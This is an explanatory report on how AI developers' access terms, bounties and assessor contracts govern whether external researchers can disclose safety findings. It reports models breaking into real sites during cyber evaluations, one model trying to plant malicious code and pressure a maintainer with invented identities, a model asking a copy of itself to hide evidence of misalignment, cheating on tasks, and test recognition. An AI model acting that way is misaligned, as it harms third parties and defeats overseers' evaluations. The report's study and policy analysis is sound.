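# Conditioning researcher access to AI models on disclosure of safety findings

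## What access terms can require of researchers

Companies that develop advanced AI models let some outsiders test them under access terms, which are the contracts, policies and programme rules that set conditions on the work. Some conditions govern the testing itself, such as which model a researcher may use and for how long. Others govern the results. A researcher who discovers that a chatbot will explain how to grow a dangerous virus may have to tell the company, show it the draft paper, delay publication, or keep the discovery secret. These terms matter because the companies also control much of what a test needs. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) counts an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure provider.

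Most of the testing is called either evaluation or red teaming. Evaluation is the broader term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies it to any activity that measures or describes a model or the organisation that runs it. A safety evaluation usually consists of tasks and a scoring rule. For example, testers ask a model to troubleshoot a virology experiment or break into a mock computer network, and record how far it gets. Red teaming is more adversarial, with testers looking for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, meaning the filters, monitors and trained refusals that should keep it from helping with harm. Both can produce a safety finding, which is a result about how a model, its safeguards or its developer's practices could cause harm or fail to prevent it.

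Whether a tester needs permission depends largely on whether the developer has published the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone with enough hardware can run, retrain or look inside a model with published weights. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, lists fifteen of its model reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. It produced twelve of them in partnership with a developer. The three with no company involvement all concern DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese model families with published weights.

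OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. Outside researchers mostly reach these models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send text to a model and receive its reply. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, attribute the practice to commercial interest and fear of misuse. They also found that researchers had dropped some projects because they lacked access to a suitable model. Anyone who can log in to a public chatbot can subject it to hostile testing, but thorough assurance often requires the developer's cooperation, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. Before a model's release, outsiders can test it only if the developer invites them. Even governments may need the developer's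 permission. Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to Britain's AI safety institute, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

### Four routes of access

The most widely available route is an ordinary API account. Researchers pay for what they use and can start the same day, and Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) says they need not contact the company first. They get the released model with its safeguards on, under the same usage policy as any other customer. This is awkward for red teamers, whose work consists of sending prompts the policy forbids.

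Subsidised researcher programmes mostly reduce what researchers pay for access. OpenAI and Anthropic each typically award up to $1,000 in API credits. OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ* limits applicants to academic, research and nonprofit organisations, while Anthropic selects for safety and alignment topics that it considers a priority. Neither programme gives access to unreleased models or suspends the usage policy. Anthropic does have an exemption process for jailbreaking research, but researchers must go through an Anthropic employee with whom they already work closely. It directs others to a bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of flaws. Larger awards can come with stricter terms. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, offers up to $50,000 in credits, but its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026) require grantees to get its written approval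 before publishing certain work. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined the public documents of ten academic access programmes, six of them at frontier laboratories. Nine stated who could apply, but six did not state how long access would last.

Early access lets researchers study a model before its release, when the developer can still fix or delay it. In December 2024 OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply by 10 January 2025 for API access to its next models, including o3-mini. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* suggested building new evaluations or controlled demonstrations of harm, and distinguished the scheme from the company's formal red teaming and third-party testing. Under OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), the company could withdraw access without notice.

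Researchers get the deepest access by contracting as third-party assessors, outside organisations that test a model by agreement with its developer. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, gives three reasons for using assessors: they can confirm safety claims, add methodological independence and supply missing expertise. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers all its assessors payment that never depends on the result, and some decline it. METR takes no money for its risk assessments and model reports, though companies have given it access and free model use.

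In 2026 this route began to include work inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes an embedded assessment as one in which the assessor's staff work with the developer's internal systems, documents and personnel, under safeguards that could include company-managed laptops, activity logs and rules about who keeps the notes. OpenAI named four outside assessors in November 2026: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ widely. Apollo is to spend four months inside the company, while OpenAI and METR had not yet agreed on METR's access. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI could in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which staff they could speak to.

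Deeper access can show assessors things that a model's ordinary answers do not. A "helpful-only" version of a model, which answers any request, lets testers measure a dangerous ability that refusals would otherwise hide. Reasoning traces, the records of a model's intermediate steps, can change how a result should be interpreted. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo gave GPT-5.5 reason to think that high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its traces contained moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test, compared with none in the comparison samples. Those signs are a reason for caution about the reassuring result, and a tester who saw only the answers would have missed them.

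Developers have reasons to limit this kind of access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to mount a cyberattack, and that detailed output probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. They think technical and legal safeguards can probably contain these risks. Non-disclosure agreements are one of those safeguards, so researchers with the most access also tend to face the strictest limits on what they may say.

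### Reporting, review, embargo and confidentiality

People often run together four things that access terms can require: telling the developer, letting the developer read the text, waiting, and staying silent.

A *reporting duty* requires the researcher to tell the developer what she found, but does not restrict whom else she tells or when. *Pre-publication review* lets the developer read a text before release and comment or ask for changes, which the author can refuse. Under an *approval right*, she may publish nothing without the developer's consent. An *embargo* bars her from publishing a finding she has already reported until a fixed period ends. A *confidentiality clause* forbids disclosure of defined information, so its effect depends on the definition. If it covers only the developer's trade secrets, a researcher can usually publish her findings without disclosing them. It may also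 cover her own results, as when OpenAI's assessor contracts treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. That restriction can end when the model is released, on a date the developer chooses.

Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that makes a model write working malware. If the access terms require only that she report findings, she can email the developer and publish her paper the same day. If they require only that she submit drafts for review, a finding she never writes up never reaches the developer. An embargo requires her to wait, for example ninety days, before publishing a finding the developer already has, even if she volunteered it, but nobody reviews her draft. A confidentiality clause alone may require her to keep the prompt from everyone else for years, but it doesn't require her to tell the developer.

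Actual access terms also differ in which of these requirements they impose. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* asks API users to report safety problems immediately and, in the same passage, welcomes research publications about the API. Researchers given early access in 2024 did not have to give OpenAI any feedback. Thinking Machines Lab's grant terms contain an approval right but no reporting duty. For the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies had no right to approve the published report, though METR had needed approval for certain earlier ones. METR needed approval again in June 2026 for its report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its informal understanding was that OpenAI was checking for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but it acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion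 that rested on non-public information (METR, 2026). Such an informal understanding has some value while relations are good, but it would be weak protection if the finding were embarrassing.

A researcher may also face the opposite requirement, to publish findings or report them to a public authority. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), recommends that evaluators maximise transparency by default and, where feasible, give other evaluators enough detail to repeat the work. A grant or public mandate could make such advice binding, and an evaluator also bound by a confidentiality clause could not fully comply with both. Contracts can reduce this conflict by allowing disclosures that the law requires.

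A safety finding reported to a government may not reach the public. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, reviews new models. In June 2026, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story, administration officials directed it to pause its public reports on those reviews. A rule that requires researchers to inform only the regulator therefore leaves customers, other researchers and rival developers whose models have the same weakness uninformed.

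### The price of access and the power to bargain

It is hard to say in general whether a developer may require researchers to share findings in exchange for access, because the terms vary so much. A bare reporting duty requires only an email from the researcher, and the developer has an obvious interest in receiving it. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models' activity spread beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test. Few people would want a tester to withhold such findings. But if the terms also give the developer a right to approve publication, it can block the findings as well as learn of them early.

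The case for requiring disclosure also depends on how the researcher gets access. A developer that shares internal documents with an assessor could reasonably have kept them private, so it seems to have a stronger claim on the assessor's findings than on the research of an account holder who bought what any customer can buy.

A researcher who relies on an API account or subsidised credits has little power to negotiate her terms. API terms are standard, and the subsidised programmes have far more applicants than they need. Anthropic, for example, sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, may reject any of them for any reason, and does not explain individual decisions. A developer will not redraft a clause for someone receiving $1,000 of credits. Her advantage is that she needs little from the company beyond the account. The model she studies is public, so other people with accounts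 can try to repeat her result, and she usually holds no company secrets that would give the developer a reason to edit her work.

A hired assessor can negotiate its access terms because it offers an expert judgement that outsiders may believe. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* described such negotiations in October 2026. People familiar with the talks said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators published; by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it sought only the redaction of confidential information, not approval rights over full reports. On Anthropic's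 account, new evaluators, who are the least able to refuse, get worse terms than established ones for the same kind of work.

Even well-known assessors depend on developers inviting them back. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated an incident in July 2026 in which agents running on OpenAI's models hacked the AI company Hugging Face. After hearing from OpenAI, they edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They stood by their findings. No clause required them to hold back, but they said the risk of deterring developers from calling in outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement when drafting and redacting. Adan and colleagues found a related dependence in twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa, where teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding or model access they relied on were never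 more than partly independent.

Researchers can respond to access terms by bargaining together. In September 2026 evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. By October, more than 200 researchers had signed the letter.

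## Duties to report findings to the developer

In its published terms for independent researchers, OpenAI asks for safety findings more often than it requires them. The clearest binding duty is in its security bug bounty, which also requires researchers to keep their findings confidential until the company allows publication. The published wording often leaves unclear at least one thing researchers would want to know before accepting a reporting term: what triggers it, what they must hand over, what the developer may do with that material, or what happens if they don't report.

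### Access without a reporting duty

OpenAI did not require feedback from the researchers it gave early access to in December 2024, but its Early Access Terms let it use any feedback they sent "without restriction". This kind of term, a feedback licence, lets the developer use what a researcher sends but does not transfer ownership or stop her from publishing the same material.

Suppose a researcher has 200 prompts that get an unreleased OpenAI model to explain how to make a poison. If she emails them to OpenAI, the company may train the model to refuse them, add them to its own tests or pass them to a contractor. The terms don't oblige it to pay her, credit her or tell her what it did. Most safety researchers would welcome a fix, but a model trained on her exact prompts may pass her test while still failing on slightly different ones. The licence gives her no way to insist that OpenAI keep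 the prompts out of training.

These terms set no penalty for failing to report findings. But OpenAI could end access without notice, which gave researchers who wanted to keep their access some reason to report anyway. The company could also review prompts and the model's replies to enforce the terms, so even a researcher who reported nothing left a record of her tests on OpenAI's systems. A report added her judgement about which few exchanges, out of perhaps thousands, showed something dangerous.

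Anthropic's description of its External Researcher Access Program includes no duty to report findings. Under those conditions alone, a recipient can find a flaw in Claude and publish it without telling the company. The conditions do cover the prompts that researchers send. Anthropic acts against an organisation when its rate of policy violations passes a threshold, and it advises research programmes with many members to share a single account. One member's jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) could therefore lead to action against everyone on the account. A red teamer in such a group has good reason to contact Anthropic before starting, even if she has no duty to report afterwards.

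The August 2026 rules of a different scheme, Anthropic's AI for Science programme, require scientists who receive credits to take part in surveys and interviews. Anthropic may keep and analyse the interview transcripts, and may publish anonymised, aggregated findings. Recipients have this duty whether or not they have discovered anything, though the rules set no specific penalty for refusing an interview. Anthropic also screens applications for biosecurity concerns before it awards credits, but the rules don't require recipients to tell it if Claude later gives them dangerous biological advice. That seems an odd omission, since a working biologist is better placed than most users to recognise such advice.

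### Requests for immediate reports

In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI asks ordinary API users to immediately report any safety or security issue they notice in the API. The request sets no minimum severity, requires no particular form of evidence and states no penalty for not reporting.

The request is hard to follow literally in jailbreak research. Models give varying answers to the same prompt, so one alarming reply might never recur, and a careful researcher would repeat the test before reporting it. An automated test can also produce hundreds of successful jailbreaks in an afternoon. Without a threshold, she cannot know whether OpenAI wants each one reported immediately or a summary at the end.

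The policy is also vague about how OpenAI will respond. The company may want to highlight a researcher's work. If a publication concerns security or misuse, the company "may want to take appropriate actions to protect our users." Blocking a published attack would fit that description. Restricting the accounts that try it, possibly including the researcher's own, might also fit.

An older, undated copy of OpenAI's *Sharing & Publication Policy* also invited researchers to give advance notice of a publication, though this was "not required". The current text lacks that sentence. Its removal didn't create a duty to give notice, but researchers no longer have an explicit assurance that notice is optional.

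The sharing policy directs reports to OpenAI's vulnerability disclosure programme, which is mostly about conventional security. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, updated on 20 November 2025, invites reports of vulnerabilities, bugs and security flaws in the company's systems. It links to a bounty page where, in a version from the same month, OpenAI excluded jailbreaks and sent people who had found one to a separate feedback form. Someone trying to comply with the sharing policy may therefore have to read two more pages to find out where to report a jailbreak.

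The strictest sentence in OpenAI's disclosure policy concerns security incidents. OpenAI asks people to report these immediately in encrypted form, and information sent this way "must be shared unconditionally". Read alone, this could seem to mean reporters give up all say over their findings, including when they may publish them.

The bounty rules support a narrower reading, that the reporter may not make her report depend on a payment or a promise. In those rules, OpenAI follows the same demand with a ban on extortion and threats, and denies its safe harbour to people who use them. Under this reading, a researcher who sends everything she has and says she will publish in ninety days has attached no condition to her report, though a nervous company might take the deadline as a threat. A jailbreak study falls under the sentence only if the researcher submits it as an incident report. The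 disclosure policy states no penalty for someone who knows of an incident and doesn't report it.

### The ban on unsolicited safety testing

OpenAI's usage policies make it risky for API users to test first and decide later whether to report. *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October 2025, prohibited "unsolicited safety testing". The ban remains in *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November. Neither version defines the phrase. On a literal reading, it covers anyone who asks ChatGPT for bomb-making instructions just to check that it refuses, unless OpenAI invited the test.

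OpenAI encourages similar work elsewhere. Its 2026 policies permit research, model evaluation and benchmarking within their limits, and its sharing policy welcomes research into the weaknesses of its models. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers red-team the applications they build on its API. A hospital that tests whether its OpenAI-based chatbot gives suicidal patients dangerous advice is following that recommendation, but an academic who sends the same prompts to the same model may be breaking the ban.

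Perhaps OpenAI means to forbid only uninvited attempts to extract harmful content, and regards tests of bias or accuracy as ordinary research. A researcher could also argue that a published welcome counts as an invitation. But a researcher who relied on either argument would be trusting her own interpretation of a rule that OpenAI enforces. OpenAI warns that people who break its rules may lose access, and *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that companies can also take legal action over such breaches.

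Some of the enforcement is automated. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If it continues past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. A red teamer's prompts look much like an attacker's, so a red teamer who runs many tests from an ordinary account could lose access before she has anything to report.

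A researcher who wants to be sure her testing is allowed therefore needs OpenAI's permission, which tends to come with conditions. The security bounty authorises testing that follows its rules, and those rules override other agreements where the two conflict. This seems to lift the ban for the systems the bounty covers. In exchange, she must report what she finds and keep the details confidential.

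The 2026 usage policies describe another route, which the 2025 text did not include. OpenAI may grant particular partners exceptions to some restrictions after considering who they are, what they plan to do and what safeguards they have. An exception may require written terms, and it covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI gives national security work as its example and does not mention safety research, but a university could presumably ask for an exception. The usage policies contain no reporting duty, but the written terms of an exception could include one. A researcher would have little room to object if her alternative was to break the rules by testing without an exception.

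OpenAI's ban on unsolicited testing seems to add little protection against attackers, and it mainly affects people who would have admitted that they were testing. OpenAI has a fair reason to want some control, since someone it catches extracting malware from a model could claim to be a researcher, and the company should not have to disprove that before closing the account. But its separate bans on malicious cyber activity and on circumventing safeguards already cover such a person.

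### Bug bounties

A company that runs a bug bounty publishes a list of the flaws it will pay for, and researchers test within the limits it sets. OpenAI runs its security bounty through the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd. In the November 2025 version, OpenAI offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws and up to $20,000 for the most serious.

These terms are much stricter than the ones for API users. A researcher who discovers a vulnerability must report it promptly and keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release. The team aims to do this within 90 days of receiving the report, but the rules don't allow the researcher to publish if it misses that target. This in effect gives OpenAI the right to approve publication, rather than only to delay it for a fixed period.

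In return, OpenAI promises to respond promptly, fix confirmed flaws in a timely manner, and credit the first person whose report of a flaw leads to a change. It also offers a safe harbour to researchers who follow the rules. A researcher who finds a flaw and does not report it has broken one of those rules, so she risks losing both the safe harbour and the reward.

OpenAI pays nothing for jailbreaks under this scheme. It explains that safety problems in a model are not discrete bugs that its staff can fix directly, and that addressing them often takes substantial research. This reasoning has some merit, because blocking one jailbreak prompt may leave many variants working, whereas a company can close a hole in its login page. OpenAI says it may still reward academic research on model safety in very limited cases.

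OpenAI also extends its safe harbour to research on model problems, provided the researcher follows the bounty policy. But the confidentiality rule refers to vulnerabilities, and the policy treats jailbreaks as a separate kind of problem, so a researcher could reasonably think she may publish a jailbreak whenever she likes. If OpenAI disagreed, she might learn only after publishing that she had no safe harbour. A cautious researcher would ask first, which would give OpenAI a say over publication that the rules may not have been meant to give it.

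In March 2026 OpenAI opened a second bounty for safety problems that do not count as security vulnerabilities. Much of it concerns agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, for example by browsing the web. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of prompt injection, in which an attacker's text hijacks someone else's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that works on one attempt in five, which would still be useful to a criminal who could try it on thousands of people.

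The safety bounty also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways of evading account restrictions. Other flaws may qualify case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. Payment therefore favours findings the company can act on quickly. A researcher who shows that a model behaves better when it recognises a test has found something important but would struggle to name a discrete remedy.

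This programme also excludes general jailbreaks. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Researchers must apply to join these campaigns, as they must for Anthropic's jailbreak bounty, so both companies choose who can be paid for reporting jailbreaks.

An applicant to a private campaign accepts its terms before she knows what she will find, so she may later regret agreeing to any secrecy they require. A company has a strong case for keeping a working prompt secret when it would help someone make a biological weapon, but a weaker case for hiding that its safeguards failed, since customers and regulators could use that information without seeing the prompt. A confidentiality clause that covered only the prompt would protect the public about as well as one that covered both, and would restrict the researcher much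 less.

### The cyber evaluation incidents of 2026

Independent researchers often have their own reasons to report a jailbreak, such as credit, money or wanting it fixed. A hired assessor may be more reluctant to report a finding that reveals the assessor's own mistake. Two outside evaluations of OpenAI's models in July 2026 produced such findings.

The first took place at Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. Its evaluation was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden information. According to OpenAI, Irregular told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The fictional target also shared its name with a real domain. One of OpenAI's models broke into the real website, apparently through a basic security weakness, and used credentials it found to operate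 the site.

Irregular told OpenAI about the problem on 29 July, after Anthropic had already uncovered it. Anthropic had searched the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found three cases in which Claude models had used Irregular's environments to gain unauthorised access to real organisations. Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July.

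The information passed from one developer to the assessor, Irregular, and then to a second developer. Irregular was well placed to pass it on because it worked for both. A contract that barred it from telling one customer about another's tests could have slowed the warning, so a reporting duty for assessors needs to account for flaws that affect several developers.

A duty to report incidents on discovery has no effect while they go unnoticed. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April, and for about three months neither company noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either. Irregular later said such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often hundreds of steps into a run, which helps explain why it missed them. A reporting duty would therefore be of little use unless the assessor monitored its tests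 closely.

Irregular was slower to inform the public. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company waited until all the relevant customers had commented, out of respect for their processes. The affected parties had received notice by then, so the delay probably did them little harm, but outsiders first learned of Irregular's error from the companies whose models it was assessing. Irregular's account concentrates on one of the three incidents that Anthropic had described, and CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* noted that it gave few details of how the company had fixed the underlying problems.

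The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran the second evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge across seven models. To measure what the models could do, AISI had given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 runs, the agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, it tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused.

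OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions. In one, it reused an access token for the code-sharing site GitHub that another developer's agent had left in public view. Neither developer could easily have reconstructed this episode from its own model's records. AISI could see what both agents did because it had run both models, which is perhaps the best argument for requiring testers to report what happens in their environments.

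AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and within about an hour it had stopped the evaluation and isolated the machines. OpenAI says that AISI informed it six days later, on 3 August, and OpenAI published its own account the next day. AISI spent part of that six-day interval reviewing the full set of runs. Because AISI had already stopped the evaluation, OpenAI could have done little more to contain the incident. Earlier notice might still have helped OpenAI check whether other partners were running its models with internet access and weakened safeguards. A reporting duty could provide early notice and still allow time for review by requiring a short warning at once and the detailed findings later.

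OpenAI mentioned no contractual deadline for either notice. It later promised clearer processes for notifying it of incidents and escalating them, which suggests that the existing arrangements were loose. Irregular called for clearer ways to coordinate between organisations and for rules, agreed in advance, on sharing transcripts. Transcripts are the most useful evidence in such a case, but they can contain stolen credentials or working attack code.

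Admitting a mistake can set an evaluator back. AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and resumed most of its evaluation work only around the start of October. A commercial assessor might lose customers during such a pause. This is a reason to put the duty to report in the contract, because evaluators are least likely to volunteer findings that reflect badly on them.

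Developers also have to decide when to report problems that arise in their own tests. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, during an internal evaluation, gained access to a website holding statistics on Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*, OpenAI spotted the activity in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox for disclosures. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts". A researcher who wants to confirm a jailbreak before reporting it could give the same explanation, but OpenAI, in its sharing policy, asks her to report immediately.

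## Developer review, approval and confidentiality

A developer that learns of a finding may also have the power to decide who else learns of it. In November 2025 OpenAI published a few paragraphs of excerpts from its agreements with third-party assessors. Under these terms, OpenAI has the right to approve publication, and most of what an assessor produces is confidential. METR's accounts suggest that OpenAI has used these powers sparingly, at least with METR, though nothing in the excerpts requires it to do so.

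### OpenAI's assessor contracts

The excerpts come from more than one agreement. Some refer to the tester as a "Supplier" and others as a "Researcher", and the Researcher wording is much more generous. OpenAI describes the excerpts as illustrative and does not say which assessors signed which version.

An assessor who signed the Supplier wording can publish her work only if her purpose is not commercial, she does not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and she has submitted the text to OpenAI and received its written approval.

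The ban on disclosing confidential information covers subjects such as OpenAI's technology, finances and customers. It also covers the "Supplier Work Product", which presumably means the tests, data and conclusions that the assessor produces for OpenAI. The agreement allows her to publish her work if she doesn't disclose confidential information, but the work itself falls under that definition, so she needs OpenAI's written permission to publish it.

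The terms of the agreement are confidential too, so an assessor who warned readers that OpenAI could have blocked her report would be disclosing one of them. OpenAI weakened this restriction when it published excerpts from the agreement, because public information no longer counts as confidential. But an assessor may still need permission to mention the rest of her contract.

The Supplier wording adds that the outputs of non-public models are confidential, as is anything the assessor creates or discovers by using them. A model counts as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by her proposed publication date. The rule stops applying once OpenAI releases the model, but she still needs written approval, because the approval condition covers all her work for OpenAI.

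The launch may not lift the rule on non-public models, because the definition applies to each version separately. Assessors often start on an early version that never goes on sale. METR, for example, began testing GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on an early version in November 2025. On 7 November it received another version, and four days later OpenAI confirmed that this was the final one. Under the Supplier wording, results from the early version would stay confidential after the launch, as would results from helpful-only models, which OpenAI lends to some assessors but does not release. The helpful-only results are valuable to the public because they show roughly what a criminal would have after getting past the safeguards.

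Under the Researcher wording, information stops being confidential two years after its disclosure, unless it is a trade secret, which stays protected for as long as it remains one. A researcher can also publish non-commercial or academic work without asking OpenAI if her information comes from a generally available version. If it comes from any other version, she needs written approval or has to wait. The wording also allows disclosures that a law or court requires, provided she tries to limit them and lets OpenAI take part in the proceedings. The Supplier excerpts contain neither the two-year limit nor the legal exception, although the full agreements may.

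Two years is a long time in AI development. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025 and was reporting on GPT-5.6 Sol by the following June. A finding that comes out after two years may help people design better tests, but most of the model's users will have stopped using it by then.

A researcher who doesn't want to wait can repeat her test on the public version after launch and publish that result. This works well if the flaw is still there, but if OpenAI fixed it before release, she cannot tell the public that it existed or how close it came to reaching them. Disclosing this would reflect well on OpenAI's testing, which worked, but it might also reveal that the company had nearly missed something serious.

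Neither wording sets a deadline for OpenAI's answer or limits its reasons for refusing. A company could therefore keep an awkward finding out of the news during a launch by taking three weeks to reply, without rejecting the report.

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. Both reasons are reasonable. An assessor may not realise that a passing detail reveals how OpenAI trained a model, and a factual mistake in her report could mislead everyone who relies on it. But a narrower clause that let OpenAI remove specified secrets and point out errors, and left the rest to the assessor, would serve both purposes. OpenAI's actual clause also lets it refuse an accurate report that contains no secrets but makes the company look bad.

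The approval right matters more because OpenAI also publishes its own summaries of assessors' work in system cards, the safety documents that accompany its models. An assessor who thinks a summary is too favorable may need OpenAI's approval to publish the results that would correct it.

OpenAI has handled disagreement more openly elsewhere. Before it released gpt-oss, a model with published weights, it asked outside assessors to review its tests of how far a criminal could retrain the model to do harm. It recorded which of their recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected others. A similar record of the changes OpenAI requests in assessors' reports would let readers judge how it reviews those reports.

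### The reports OpenAI approved

OpenAI lists three examples of reports published after its review: METR's on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5. These examples show that assessors can get approval, but not how often OpenAI has refused it or what assessors left out because they expected a refusal.

Lucas Sato of METR wrote in an online comment that the review of METR's GPT-5 report removed details and exact wording from an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning traces, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. Sato said that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and that the review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

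The cuts to the checklist probably matter most to readers. METR uses the checklist to ask a developer about things it cannot easily test from outside, such as whether training gave the model a reason to hide its abilities. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements of GPT-5 were not misleading. METR's confidence therefore depended partly on answers from the company whose model it was assessing, and readers could not see those answers in full.

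Three months later, METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included a table summarising OpenAI's assurances, with a warning that METR had not verified them. One entry records only that OpenAI shared confidential information related to METR's assumptions. METR had used those assumptions to forecast that, over the next six months, OpenAI's models would probably still fail more than half the time on software tasks that take a skilled engineer more than 20 hours. For instance, METR had guessed that OpenAI might have been using equally capable models internally for 60 days before release. The confidential information made METR more confident in the 20-hour limit.

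Readers of that report know that the secret evidence was reassuring, but they cannot weigh it. METR was open about this, and it would be unreasonable to expect OpenAI to publish its internal schedule. Still, the forecast depends on secret evidence, and OpenAI had the legal power to block conclusions of that kind.

METR discloses that power in its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, which both open with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve them. The communications team's involvement is a little odd, given that such teams usually look after a company's reputation and METR's informal understanding was that OpenAI was checking only for confidential material. METR also believes it can freely publish any part of an evaluation that depended only on access that has since become public. That is more freedom than the Supplier wording appears to give,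 so METR may have signed different terms.

The best evidence that OpenAI does not use its review to suppress unfavorable findings is that it has approved reports containing them. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR wrote that it had detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The cheating made METR's main measure, the length of task a model can complete half the time, almost useless. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

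METR also disclosed incidents that OpenAI had told it about, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI could probably have stopped METR from drawing conclusions from those incidents, because METR knew of them only through non-public information.

But METR drew a partly favourable conclusion about OpenAI from the incidents, arguing that a company that catches and reports overt misbehaviour would probably notice something worse. OpenAI might be less relaxed about a report that found its monitoring had failed.

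A developer can influence a report even without an approval right. In the pilot behind METR's Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI decided which of their non-public information could appear in the public text. METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some interesting supporting details were left out without a note. METR also sent participants a courtesy draft a week before publication and made minor edits after hearing from them.

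Each company could also leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its information. This seems a bigger gap than the redactions, because a company with alarming private results could have withdrawn and the report would have covered the others with no sign that one was missing. To their credit, all four companies stayed.

METR adds that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim because the claim was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. A careful editor would do the same, but METR also acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement, including how hard it pushed back on redactions.

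### Anthropic's usage-data pilot

Anthropic (2026) accepted much narrower review rights in a pilot in which three outside research groups, from Stanford University, the University of Oxford and METR, studied how people use Claude. Each study drew on roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, which the researchers never read. The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a user wanted, and Claude answered them for every conversation. A tool called Anthropic Insights then grouped similar answers into clusters and reported the size of each.

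The agreements limited Anthropic's review to user privacy, information that could help people violate its usage policies, its confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. The researchers had the final say on everything else and could publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic.

Anthropic exercised most of its control before it gave the researchers the data. Its staff read every cluster and changed or removed some of them. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports how many of each.

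| Research group | Clusters redacted or removed | Conversations in those clusters |
|---|---|---|
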